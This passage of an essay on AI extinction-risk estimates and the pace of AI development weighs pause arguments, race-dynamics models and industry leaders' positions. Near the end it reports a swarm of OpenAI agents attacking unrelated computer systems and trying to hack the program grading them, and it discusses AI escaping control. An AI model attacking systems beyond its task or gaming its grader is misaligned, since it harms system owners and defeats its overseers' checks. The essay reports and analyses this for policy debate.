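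Someone whose low estimate depends on institutions faces that high bar too, but has a separate reason to worry about speeding up. If development moved too fast for regulators and their chance of failing rose from 2% to 4%, p(doom) would double from 1% to 2%. That increase would cancel out the benefit of getting AI sixteen months sooner.

### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case for low risk mostly on institutions, and partly on limits to what AI can do. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to change society over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories, and Narayanan and Kapoor think organizations will need similar time to adapt to AI. They also distinguish a system's capability from the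 power people give it, since a company can use a very capable model without letting it run anything important.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't offer a low p(doom) of their own. In 2024 they argued that estimates of AI existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have no record of similar events to calculate from and no tested theory to use instead.

They favor a policy of resilience, which means making society better at limiting damage and recovering from it, whatever the cause. They would fund research on risks, track accidents, protect whistleblowers and strengthen defenses against attacks that AI makes easier. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few closely watched companies, since everyone would then depend on those companies never failing. They also want governments to help people adopt AI where it is useful. So they reject a pause, but they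 don't think building stronger models sooner is the main way to get AI's benefits.

Resilience works only if people survive a disaster and can recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor's position therefore depends on their being right that AI won't gain uncontrollable power before people notice, as well as on a general preference for flexible policy. In late 2025, the magazine *Asterisk* published a list of points on which they agreed with Kokotajlo, Lifland and other forecasters. Both sides accepted that alignment was unsolved, and that a much stronger AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Evidence that such an AI was about to arrive could presumably change the policies Narayanan and Kapoor support without changing their values.

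### Objections to what AI companies do now

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argue that fantasies of utopia or apocalypse distract people from the harm AI companies already do by exploiting workers, taking data and flooding the world with synthetic text. They made this argument with two colleagues in reply to the pause letter of March 2023. They also criticized the race to build ever larger models, which they blamed on the profit motive, and denied that society had to adapt to it. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for the safety of their products.

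Both have since extended the argument. In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so engineers should build systems with clearly defined purposes. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that doomers and boosters promote the same exaggerated idea of what AI can do. Someone who agrees with them can dismiss the risk of extinction and still object to building AGI at all.

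*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the reaction to the letter as the start of an identity-based conflict between people worried about existing harms and people worried about future ones. The two groups are not necessarily allies, though they often want to restrain the same companies and agree on the pace of AI development.

Their dispute also shows that Riggs's test assumes a year without more powerful AI is a loss. If rapid development currently does more harm than good, slowing down is better even at a p(doom) of zero. Gary Marcus takes up that question in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026). His list of harms includes fake pornography, phishing scams, disinformation, surveillance, the use of artists' work without permission and a wave of hacking in October 2026. He adds that the effects on jobs have so far been milder than some people expected.

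A slower pace would help with only some of these harms. People can make fake pornography with models that already exist, so pausing development of stronger ones wouldn't stop them. Laws about how people use AI would do more. The case for slowing down is stronger for hacking, where each new model may find weaknesses that its predecessors missed, though defenders can use the new models too.

Distrust of AI companies can also lead people who doubt the extinction forecasts to want outside control. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that researchers who warn of extinction are sincere, but sees no reason for anyone else to believe them. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, says that the problems from AI are widespread and multiplying, but that none of them involves "a digital demon that kills us all".

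### Gary Marcus on regulation

Gary Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but doubts that machines will try to take over any time soon or could kill everyone if they did. He argues that people live in too many places and are too genetically varied and resilient to be wiped out. This argument gives much less reason to doubt that AI could cause a disaster that kills millions. In October 2026, Marcus warned that AI would cause deaths and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety framework was enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

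Marcus also fears that OpenAI and Anthropic are gaining too much power. If they kept it permanently, the result might count as doom under a broad definition, so his low estimate of extinction risk doesn't necessarily mean he considers every existential risk low. He partly blames doomers for the companies' growing power, because he thinks their warnings attract billions in investment. But investors have other reasons to fund AI companies, and it's hard to tell how much difference the warnings make.

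Marcus wants both liability and regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) responds to the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks, who had presented lawsuits as an alternative to regulation. He agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but points out that airlines and aircraft makers face both lawsuits and safety rules. When Senator Josh Hawley asked him in 2023 whether lawsuits alone might be enough, Marcus answered that a case can take a decade or more and that existing law does not fully cover problems such as mass-produced misinformation.

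Governments can regulate a technology without limiting how fast it improves. Aviation regulators must approve a new aircraft before it carries passengers, but they don't limit how much better it may be than the last one. A regulator like the one Marcus proposes could treat AI the same way. His boycott would probably slow development more directly, by taking revenue from the companies that build the largest models.

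### What Steven Pinker supports

The psychologist Steven Pinker is better known for disputing extinction scenarios than for any view on how fast AI should be developed. In comments reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called the discussion of AI's existential threat "unmoored" from what people know about evolution, psychology and real AI. He thought its participants reached their conclusions by piling one dubious assumption on another.

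Pinker's main opponent has been Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. In one of its endings, an AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons. Alexander has put the probability of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. On September 20, 2026, he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such debates reward clever put-downs. He also stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous".

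Pinker argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit. Any intelligent system solves some problems better than others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that he needed only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will be more intelligent still. He pointed out that Pinker had doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome simple failures of reasoning, and in 2023 that AI would improve exponentially. Since then, an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

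Alexander is right that this record makes it unreasonable to expect AI to stall just short of human ability, but the record doesn't settle the point about experiments. An AI that had to run slow experiments to learn biology would find it harder to design a perfect plague, though it would also take longer to cure aging. AI's results in mathematics weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less than they weaken a general expectation of weak AI, because a model can prove a theorem without anyone giving it control of a power station.

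Pinker returned to the subject on November 23, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Its subtitle distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom", and his September letter appeared under a line acknowledging that the dangers of AI are real. He had made a similar distinction in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he argued that engineers develop AI gradually, test it before use and keep adjusting it for safety, as they do with other technologies. This argument supports a low estimate, but it depends on continued testing.

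Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, describes the policies more directly. Writing satirically in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Robbins complains that Alexander and Pinker agree on nearly everything practical, since both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Pinker's list of safeguards includes making companies liable and having them pay for harm, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. Robbins also quotes Pinker calling Alexander's percentages "moods with decimal points". A satire is weak evidence for the details, but this one fits what Pinker has written about real dangers and engineering tests.

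Marcus's signature on *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic unsafe, is weaker evidence of his views on the pace of AI development, because people who disagree sharply about pace can still agree that one company is misleading the public. The Center for AI Safety announced the statement on November 18 in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) and described it as the work of a rare coalition. The other signatories include Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, and Nate Soares, who wants to stop superintelligence altogether.

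Pinker therefore supports rules but not a ban, which separates him from accelerationists who want AI left alone. His support for liability and testing doesn't show that he wants slower progress, since both are also compatible with letting companies go as fast as they safely can.

### Why one percent is not negligible

A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who now die from all causes in a year, though 1% can sound like a dismissal of the risk in disputes with people like Alexander. One self-described critic of doomers, whose own estimate is under 0.1%, thinks that anyone who really believes 1% or 5% should basically be on the doomers' side.

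By Riggs's test, eliminating the entire 1% risk would justify at most sixteen months of delay for someone who counts only living people, so it wouldn't justify a long pause. The 80 million figure is a much better argument for spending money on safety than for a long pause, since the spending doesn't have to postpone any cures.

A self-described "defensive accelerationist", who wants to promote both AI innovation and safety, makes that case while estimating p(doom) at 2.76% over the next 15 years. This writer values humanity's survival at $1 quadrillion, about ten years of world output, so removing a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction would be worth $1 trillion. The valuation is modest at $125,000 per person, half of what Jones assumes a single year of American life is worth.

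However, $1 trillion is the value of removing the whole risk, and no research program is certain to do that. A program that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $100 billion. At the writer's own risk estimate of 2.76%, the same program would be worth $2.76 trillion, so the argument doesn't depend on safety research working especially well.

The writer also argues that too much caution causes a finite loss, while extinction would be a nearly infinite one. But if the loss from extinction were effectively infinite, no benefit could justify building AI at any risk above zero, yet the writer wants to build it.

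A better argument is that a low estimate should account for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk is 0.01%, but gives a 10% chance that Alexander's lower figure of 20% is correct. Their overall p(doom) is about 2%. To keep it under 0.1%, they would have to give Alexander's figure less than about a 0.5% chance of being correct. Some people may be that confident, but ridiculing the paperclip scenario doesn't justify it, because AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

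Multiplying the probability of catastrophe by its stakes becomes much less useful when the probability is very small. The critic whose estimate is under 0.1% is wary of doing so when the stakes are enormous, because nobody can tell 0.09% from a figure many times smaller. That is a fair reason for someone near LeCun's estimate to ignore the calculation, but not for someone at 1%. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) argued that a person can accept that the risk is small and AI's promise large, and still want at least modest resources to go to safety.

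### Whether safety work means delay

An accelerationist can accept all this and answer that safety work needn't slow AI development, because governments can pay for research while companies keep building. Some opponents of a pause already take this position. For instance, segyges worries that campaigning for a pause makes it harder to get interpretability research (the study of what happens inside AI models), safety evaluations and criteria for releasing new models.

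The reply is convincing for most research, including the shift of computing power from customers to safety in Gan's model, but less so for rules that companies must follow. Alexander has argued that the safety rules under discussion in the United States would add only 1–2% to companies' overhead. A critic quoted on the blog Strange Loop Canon answered that this would be true only if evaluators could work separately from everyone else, whereas in practice people have to coordinate with them, which slows the whole organization.

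Even so, rules that slow AI development slightly may be worth accepting. If AI is five years away and the rules slow development by 2%, it arrives about five weeks late. By Riggs's test, that delay is justified if the rules reduce the risk by about 0.075 percentage points, which is a thirteenth of the total for someone who estimates the risk at 1%. If the rules slow development by 20%, the delay is a full year, and they would have to remove three-quarters of that person's estimated risk. Someone who estimates the risk at 0.01% couldn't justify even the five-week delay on these grounds.

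The accelerationist reply fails against release criteria. These criteria protect people only if models that fail them have to wait, but someone who thinks AI is safe should expect nearly every model to pass, with little delay. Their worry has to be false alarms. If a test wrongly held back one safe model in ten for six months, the average delay would be under three weeks, which would do about as much harm as 0.04 percentage points of existential risk. At a p(doom) of 1%, the test would be worthwhile if it removed a twenty-fifth of the risk.

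## High estimates alongside rapid development

Dario Amodei of Anthropic put his p(doom) at 25% at a conference in Washington on September 17, 2025, though he said he hated the term, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Axios reported in September 2026 that Elon Musk, founder of xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Amodei in signing a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All four kept competing to build more powerful models. In September 2026, Amodei said "We need to slow down" in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The other three soon backed the idea of pacing development, but their companies are still competing.

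Amodei's 25% covers more than extinction. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* takes it to include badly misused AI and threats to whole societies, and reports that Amodei cares more about the other 75%, in which things go "really, really well". But even if only half of the 25% were extinction, a year's delay would need to remove only about a seventeenth of that risk to pass Riggs's test. So someone who gives such an estimate and still builds quickly must think stopping would remove hardly any of the risk, or want something the test leaves out.

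### Why stopping alone may not help

The usual explanation is competition. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals didn't, the world would still get powerful AI, and Anthropic would have less say in how it was built. Amodei has called the transition to powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Someone who believes the transition is inevitable would think the only choice left is who builds the technology.

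Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this choice for two rivals, which could be companies or countries. Whoever deploys AGI first pays a cost I and, if the AI turns out to be safe, wins a prize V. The chance that it is safe is π. If it isn't, both sides suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

deploying first = π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

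letting the rival deploy = −(1 − π) × D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a company compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the cost of deploying is 1, a catastrophe would cost each side 100, and the chance of one is 25%. Each company will then race for any prize above 1.33, although deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 34.7. Tan calls the range between these numbers the "suicide region", because a company in it deploys even though it expects to lose. If a catastrophe would cost 200 instead, the second number rises to 68 and the first doesn't change, so the region grows and companies still race for the same prizes.

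Fear can even speed up the race if each company thinks it is more careful than its rival. In the same example, a company that puts its own chance of success at 75% and its rival's at 70% gains an extra 5 by going first, because it lowers the risk of a catastrophe counted as a loss of 100. That gain is more than the cost of deploying, so the company would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning behind it in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. But at most one company can be the safest, so the others are raising the risk by trying to get ahead of it.

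The cancellation assumes that the rival is certain to deploy equally dangerous AI if the company waits. If the chance of this is only 90%, and otherwise nobody deploys, the prize needed to justify going first rises from 1.33 to 4.67. At a 50% chance, it rises to 18. The size of the catastrophe matters again in these cases because waiting might prevent it. Tan contrasts his result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can stably hold back if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. He says the results differ because their model covers the decision to start a race, while his begins with the race under way.

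Even if Tan is right, his model gives companies no reason to oppose a rule that binds everyone, because two companies in the suicide region would both be better off if neither deployed. So someone can have a high p(doom), race as hard as possible, and sincerely want the whole industry to slow down.

Such a rule would have to change what the companies stand to gain or lose. Tan suggests making a company deposit money that it forfeits if it deploys AI without a safety certificate. To make companies as cautious as society would want, the deposit would have to be twice what each side would lose in the catastrophe, which Tan admits is more than any company or country could pay. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize, but in the example above the loser would have to receive about 49% of it, so winning would bring little more than losing. Smaller deposits and shares would still help. Tan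 doubts that a frightening accident would help much unless it led governments to adopt such measures.

### When companies would slow down unaided

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, and each can see the other's progress. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the companies can. There is no danger while the leading company's AI stays within what safety researchers can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can happen at any moment, and it may become more likely as the leader gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

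Whether the companies slow down depends on how the risk compares with the profits they would give up. Suppose a company's own progress at full speed adds 40 percentage points to its annual profit growth, its rival's subtracts 30, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both companies race, their profits grow 10% a year. If both slow to the pace of safety, their profits grow 5% a year. A company that slows down alone gives up 20 points of growth, half of what its own progress adds at full speed.

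These differences set the model's two cutoffs. In the simplest case, where any lead over safety is equally dangerous, the companies race if the risk of disaster is below 5% a year. Above 20% a year, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a company does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between 5% and 20%, the companies could end up either racing or pacing. Both would prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

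A p(doom) of 25% could be above or below the lower cutoff, depending on the period it covers. Spread evenly over ten years, it is about 2.9% a year, and the companies race. Over five years, it is 5.8% a year, and they might race or might not. They would be certain to abandon a permanent race only if the whole 25% fell within about 17 months.

Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company that speeds up without its rival noticing can build a lead that it keeps after the rival responds. At a risk of 5.8% a year and a discount rate of 12%, pacing lasts in this example only if a company can't hide its progress for more than about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that companies let outside evaluators track their unreleased models. Faster safety research also helps, because companies then gain less by developing AI faster than that research advances.

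The companies in this model care only about profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that these companies would find it easier to slow down if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. A chief executive who puts the risk at 25%, and expects to die along with everyone else if AI goes wrong, therefore has less excuse for racing than the companies in the model do.

The two models could each fit a different stage of the race. AI companies now release new systems every few months and watch each other closely, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But if the first company to build AGI could quickly dominate the others, Tan's model would fit the last stage better. He expects that good monitoring would calm the race while both sides were far from AGI, but that a company about to lose might later deploy something unsafe.

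### Fear of extinction and impatience

Competition explains why a company might race to develop AI despite the risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that the risk itself also weakens people's desire to prevent it, because people who doubt they have a future care less about it.

Ordinary death has a weaker effect of this kind, because someone who cares about their children can still value a benefit the children will enjoy after that person dies. Extinction would kill the children too. In the simplest version of the model, the population is constant, people care about their descendants as much as themselves, and nothing else makes them impatient. The risk of individual death then has no effect on how much they value future benefits, and a benefit t years away is worth (1 − M)^t of its value today, where M is the yearly risk of extinction. If M is 0.1%, a benefit 30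 years away keeps 97% of its value. If M is 2%, it keeps only 55%, so a safety project that pays off in 30 years looks much less attractive.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception: people may still support a measure they believe will lower the risk. This exception is very large, since anyone who campaigns for a pause believes a pause will lower the risk. The paradox applies best to people who think that extinction is likely and that little can be done about it.

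It also applies better to a danger that returns every year than to a single dangerous transition. Cutting a yearly risk from 2% to 1% raises humanity's expected future from 50 years to 100, while cutting it from 10% to 9% raises it from 10 years to about 11. Each point of safety is therefore worth less when the yearly risk is higher. But many people who give a p(doom) mean the risk from one transition to superintelligence, after which the danger is over. Cutting that risk by one percentage point saves 1% of the future whether the starting estimate is 2% or 50%.

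The effect may also be too small to notice. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, and an extra two percentage points would hardly change that. The increase would matter more to a government that used the 5% rate common in economic models.

Impatience can also make people less eager for AI. In Bostrom's 2026 paper, discounting future years more than halved the highest risk worth taking, because most of the extra life that AI might provide is far away. Growiec and Prettner's argument therefore helps explain why people spend too little on safety, but not why anyone who fears AI would hurry to build it.

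### Selfish reasons and welcome successors

An old person who wants to live much longer may have a good selfish reason to hurry AGI development. The EA Forum post *a simple model of agi deployment risk* explains why people who care mostly about their own survival will take larger risks than would be best for humanity. Suppose the risk from deploying AGI falls by 10% a year, and something else has a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity each year. A planner who cares only about humanity's survival should wait until the risk falls to about 1%. But a 75-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 3% chance of dying each year. If AGI would cure aging, one who cared only about their own survival should deploy it once the risk fell to about 22%.

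This doesn't explain the behavior of Amodei or Altman, who are in their early forties. The chance of dying at that age is around 0.2% a year, which gives a cutoff of about 2%. Their cutoff could be much higher if they expected safety research to make little progress, but Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Company founders can be selfish in other ways. A sale of shares could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, according to Axios, and the founders would get much of the gains from success while everyone on Earth shared the risk. But money alone is a weak motive for such a dangerous gamble, because in Jones's model people who are already rich should risk very little to become richer. Power and a place in history, which his model doesn't include, may be stronger motives.

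Some people would accept human extinction, or at least the end of human control, if AI carried on in humanity's place. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who helped found reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI and not fear it. Musk has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, once called him a "speciesist" for putting humans first, and that this disagreement was one reason he helped start OpenAI, which became another competitor in AI development.

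People who welcome AI successors, such as the founders of e/acc, can favor rapid development even with a very high p(doom). But they should care what the successors are like. If there is a 30% chance that the first superintelligence would be unconscious or would fill the universe with something worthless, and five more years of research would halve that chance, hurrying is a poor way to get the successors they want. Their position supports rapid development only if they think almost any superintelligence would be a worthy heir, or that researchers can't improve the odds.

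Amodei and Musk don't seem to be in this group. They describe catastrophe as something to avoid, and Musk quarreled with Page over it.

### Fear that a pause would never end

Others would rather take a moderate risk now than miss their only chance to build superintelligence. wolajacy expects a pause to cause an AI winter, and considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, wolajacy argues that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". In wolajacy's account, AI advances because computing gets cheaper and investors spend more, so an AI winter would leave only the slow improvement in computing.

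Whether this justifies going ahead depends on how likely a pause is to become permanent. Suppose the risk is 20% today and a pause would lower it to 10%. If never building superintelligence is as bad as extinction, a pause is better only if its chance of becoming permanent is below 11%. If ordinary life without superintelligence is worth half as much as success, that limit rises to 25%. Now suppose the risk is 2%, a pause would halve it, and never building superintelligence is again as bad as extinction. Going ahead is then better even if the chance of a permanent pause is just over 1%. So fear of a permanent pause is a much stronger reason to go ahead for people with low estimates than for people with high ones.

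Grace doubts that a halt would last forever. She compares the fear that it would to refusing to let someone put out the fire that is burning you because you might never get warm again. People who want superintelligence today have no special reason to think later generations will be less able to build it. The opposing view seems so strange to her that she admits she may be missing something.

wolajacy's own account gives some support to Grace. If the cost of computing kept halving every two or three years, it would fall a thousandfold in 20 to 30 years, and training a powerful model would no longer require an investment boom. An AI winter could therefore be very costly to people who are old today without being permanent. A ban that governments kept enforcing could last longer, but that is a different danger from losing investors.

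Yudkowsky and Soares also want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and would consider it a great tragedy if that never happened. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky recalls spending several years as an accelerationist before he realized that AI wouldn't be aligned automatically. He and Soares reject the idea that superintelligence must be built now or never, because they think people can take the time to do it properly. They disagree with wolajacy mostly about whether a pause would end and how dangerous it would be to continue development.

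### What the companies' conduct shows

A simpler explanation is that the leaders don't believe their own numbers. When Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in September 2026, many people took his post for a blunder or for deliberate "fear marketing" before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Axios pointed out that some of the most influential people in AI had been giving similar warnings for years. They include Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Companies can profit from making their products sound powerful, but this doesn't show the warnings are insincere.

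Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic just before Hubinger's post, warned that the industry hadn't internalized the "civilizational stakes" of rushing toward superintelligence. Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic only a few months earlier, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. According to a reporter interviewed on TPT, a public television station, Coxon decided that competition and the race with China kept any company from building AI safely, and he wanted the government to get involved. This resembles Tan's view of the race, in which even a careful company can't risk waiting.

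The November 2026 statement organized by the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of hypocrisy more directly, saying the company was warning the world about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also criticized Anthropic for dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week.

Amodei defended his approach twelve days after the statement came out, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he gave three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

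That promise is hard to reconcile with the first reason. If authoritarian states would keep developing AI anyway, stopping would leave AI to them no matter what Anthropic had learned about safety. Amodei may mean that Anthropic would stop only if it thought its own AI was no safer than theirs, but he gave no probability of catastrophe at which it would stop.

Amodei also committed Anthropic to an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new model to help develop its successors. Lifland estimates that continuing this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A four-week delay passes Riggs's test if it lowers the risk by 0.06 percentage points, a tiny part of 25%. Anthropic can therefore easily justify the experiment, which is weak evidence of how much the company would give up for safety.

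Geoffrey Irving, whose own estimate is about 50%, proposes a more demanding step in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), a response to Scott Alexander's criticism of companies pausing alone. He suggests that one leading company stop its capability research, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if its rivals don't follow. This answers much of the argument from competition, because the company would give up its position only until it found out whether others would stop too.

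One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples suggests that a leader could lose little by such an attempt. A company with a small lead slows to the pace of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader resumes and ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed down. If the rival joins it at that pace, the leader ends up with about 7% more, so the attempt is worth making if the chance of that is more than about one in six. The example is illustrative and doesn't measure the real AI industry, where several rivals might have to agree. But a leader who believes that the risk is 25% should be more willing to try than this company, which cares only about its profits.

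Racing by itself is therefore poor evidence that a leader's p(doom) is really low. Refusing to try a conditional pause even when rivals seemed likely to join, or opposing rules that would slow every company equally, would be better evidence. But even a leader with a high p(doom) might refuse a pause, since Irving notes that a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had followed, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

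## Optimism about benefits combined with concern about risk

Many of the people who expect the most from AI are also afraid of it. In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors how it could become worth more than $2 trillion and also warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The hope and the fear both depend on AI becoming extremely capable, so a person can hold both without hypocrisy or confusion.

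Suppose someone thinks that powerful AI would have a 70% chance of making the world wonderful and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they think there is only a 10% chance that anyone will build it, their overall probabilities are 7% for the wonderful outcome and 2% for the catastrophe. If they raise that 10% to 80% after seeing new models, both overall probabilities rise eightfold, to 56% and 16%, and they become more hopeful and more worried at the same time.

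The probabilities someone gives to a wonderful future and to doom conflict only if they add up to more than 100%. Someone who is 90% sure of a wonderful future can still have a p(doom) of 10%. By Riggs's test, that person should accept a year's delay if it removes a thirteenth of that risk. In a 2023 survey led by Grace, 48% of the researchers who expected more good than bad from superhuman AI still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

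Larger benefits from AI also make safety more valuable. Suppose death is worth 0, ordinary life 1 and success with AI 2. Shifting one percentage point of probability from catastrophe to success is then worth 0.02. If success is worth 20, the same shift is worth 0.2, so people should be willing to spend ten times as much on safety. But larger benefits don't give someone who counts only living people a reason to accept a longer delay. Anyone who dies during the delay loses those benefits too, so their size cancels out of Riggs's test.

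Barnett objects that the same abilities make general AI agents both useful and dangerous, so caution means giving up some of the benefits. An agent that could run a drug company by itself would have to make long plans, manage money and get around obstacles, and it could use all those abilities to do harm. If rules keep agents weak or closely supervised, they won't be able to do much of the work people want from them.

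Barnett is right that caution has drawbacks, but someone can accept them and still be optimistic about AI's benefits. Some precautions also have few drawbacks. Protecting a model from theft takes nothing away from its customers, and keeping an agent from breaking into computers it wasn't asked to access makes it more useful as well as safer.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out a program that combines hope and fear in *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually leads to deaths. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it could overtake humans as the most capable minds on Earth. He has put his p(doom) at about 10%.

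Buterin called his program d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", though he also uses it for "decentralized" and "democratic". He wants people to speed up technologies selectively, favoring those that make defending easier than attacking. His examples include vaccines, air filters, early detection of new diseases, software mathematically proved to be secure, and tools that help the public judge disputed claims.

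Buterin also has political reasons. People who can protect themselves from hackers and epidemics have less need for a powerful government or company to protect them. He therefore distrusts plans in which one careful group builds superintelligence first and then keeps everyone else safe.

In January 2025, Buterin explained how he would slow AI down if necessary. He would first make the people who develop, deploy and use AI liable for the harm it does. If that wasn't enough, he would support a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies. One set of signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could shut down one country's computers while leaving its rival's running. To pass Riggs's test, the soft pause would have to reduce the risk by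 between 0.75 and 1.5 percentage points, or between a thirteenth and a seventh of Buterin's estimate.

Barnett's point about general agents is awkward for d/acc because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can find the same flaws for a thief. Buterin could try to get the model to the engineers first, but that would mean controlling access to a technology rather than choosing a defensive one. Air filters and secure software also wouldn't do much against a superintelligence that invented attacks nobody had prepared for, though they should help more against people who misuse AI and against moderately capable systems.

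### How Amodei came to support a slowdown

Dario Amodei has expressed both hope and fear about AI for years, but his view of how fast it should be developed has changed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He said he talked so much about risks because he saw them as the only obstacle to a very good future.

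In January 2026, he turned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". He warned of AI escaping human control, people using AI to kill on a large scale or seize power, and economic upheaval. But he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building powerful AI was too simple for that to work, and that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies held back.

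In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. In the four years before the essay, AI models had gone from struggling to write any sensible code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

In July 2026, Amodei and 1,170 other employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI "could help create a dramatically better future", but that this wasn't guaranteed. They feared that once AI automated AI research, its capabilities would grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked Washington to back work across countries on the technical and political means of slowing automated AI research, should that become necessary.

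The statement asked for the means to slow AI development but did not call for a slowdown yet, so someone could sign it while believing that a slowdown would probably never be necessary. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote of a "possible need" for coordination. Leo Gao of OpenAI went much further, describing "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, agreed with the signers that there is empirical evidence of rapid progress toward automating AI research.

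On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities and gave two reasons. He still thought AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

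The incident is good evidence that developers can't yet control their agents reliably, but any estimate of the damage a later swarm could do is a forecast. Even a ruined internet would fall far short of extinction, which makes the second reason easier for people with a low p(doom) to accept. They can want to prevent a disaster of that size without believing that AI will kill everyone.

Amodei's plan has three steps:

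1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
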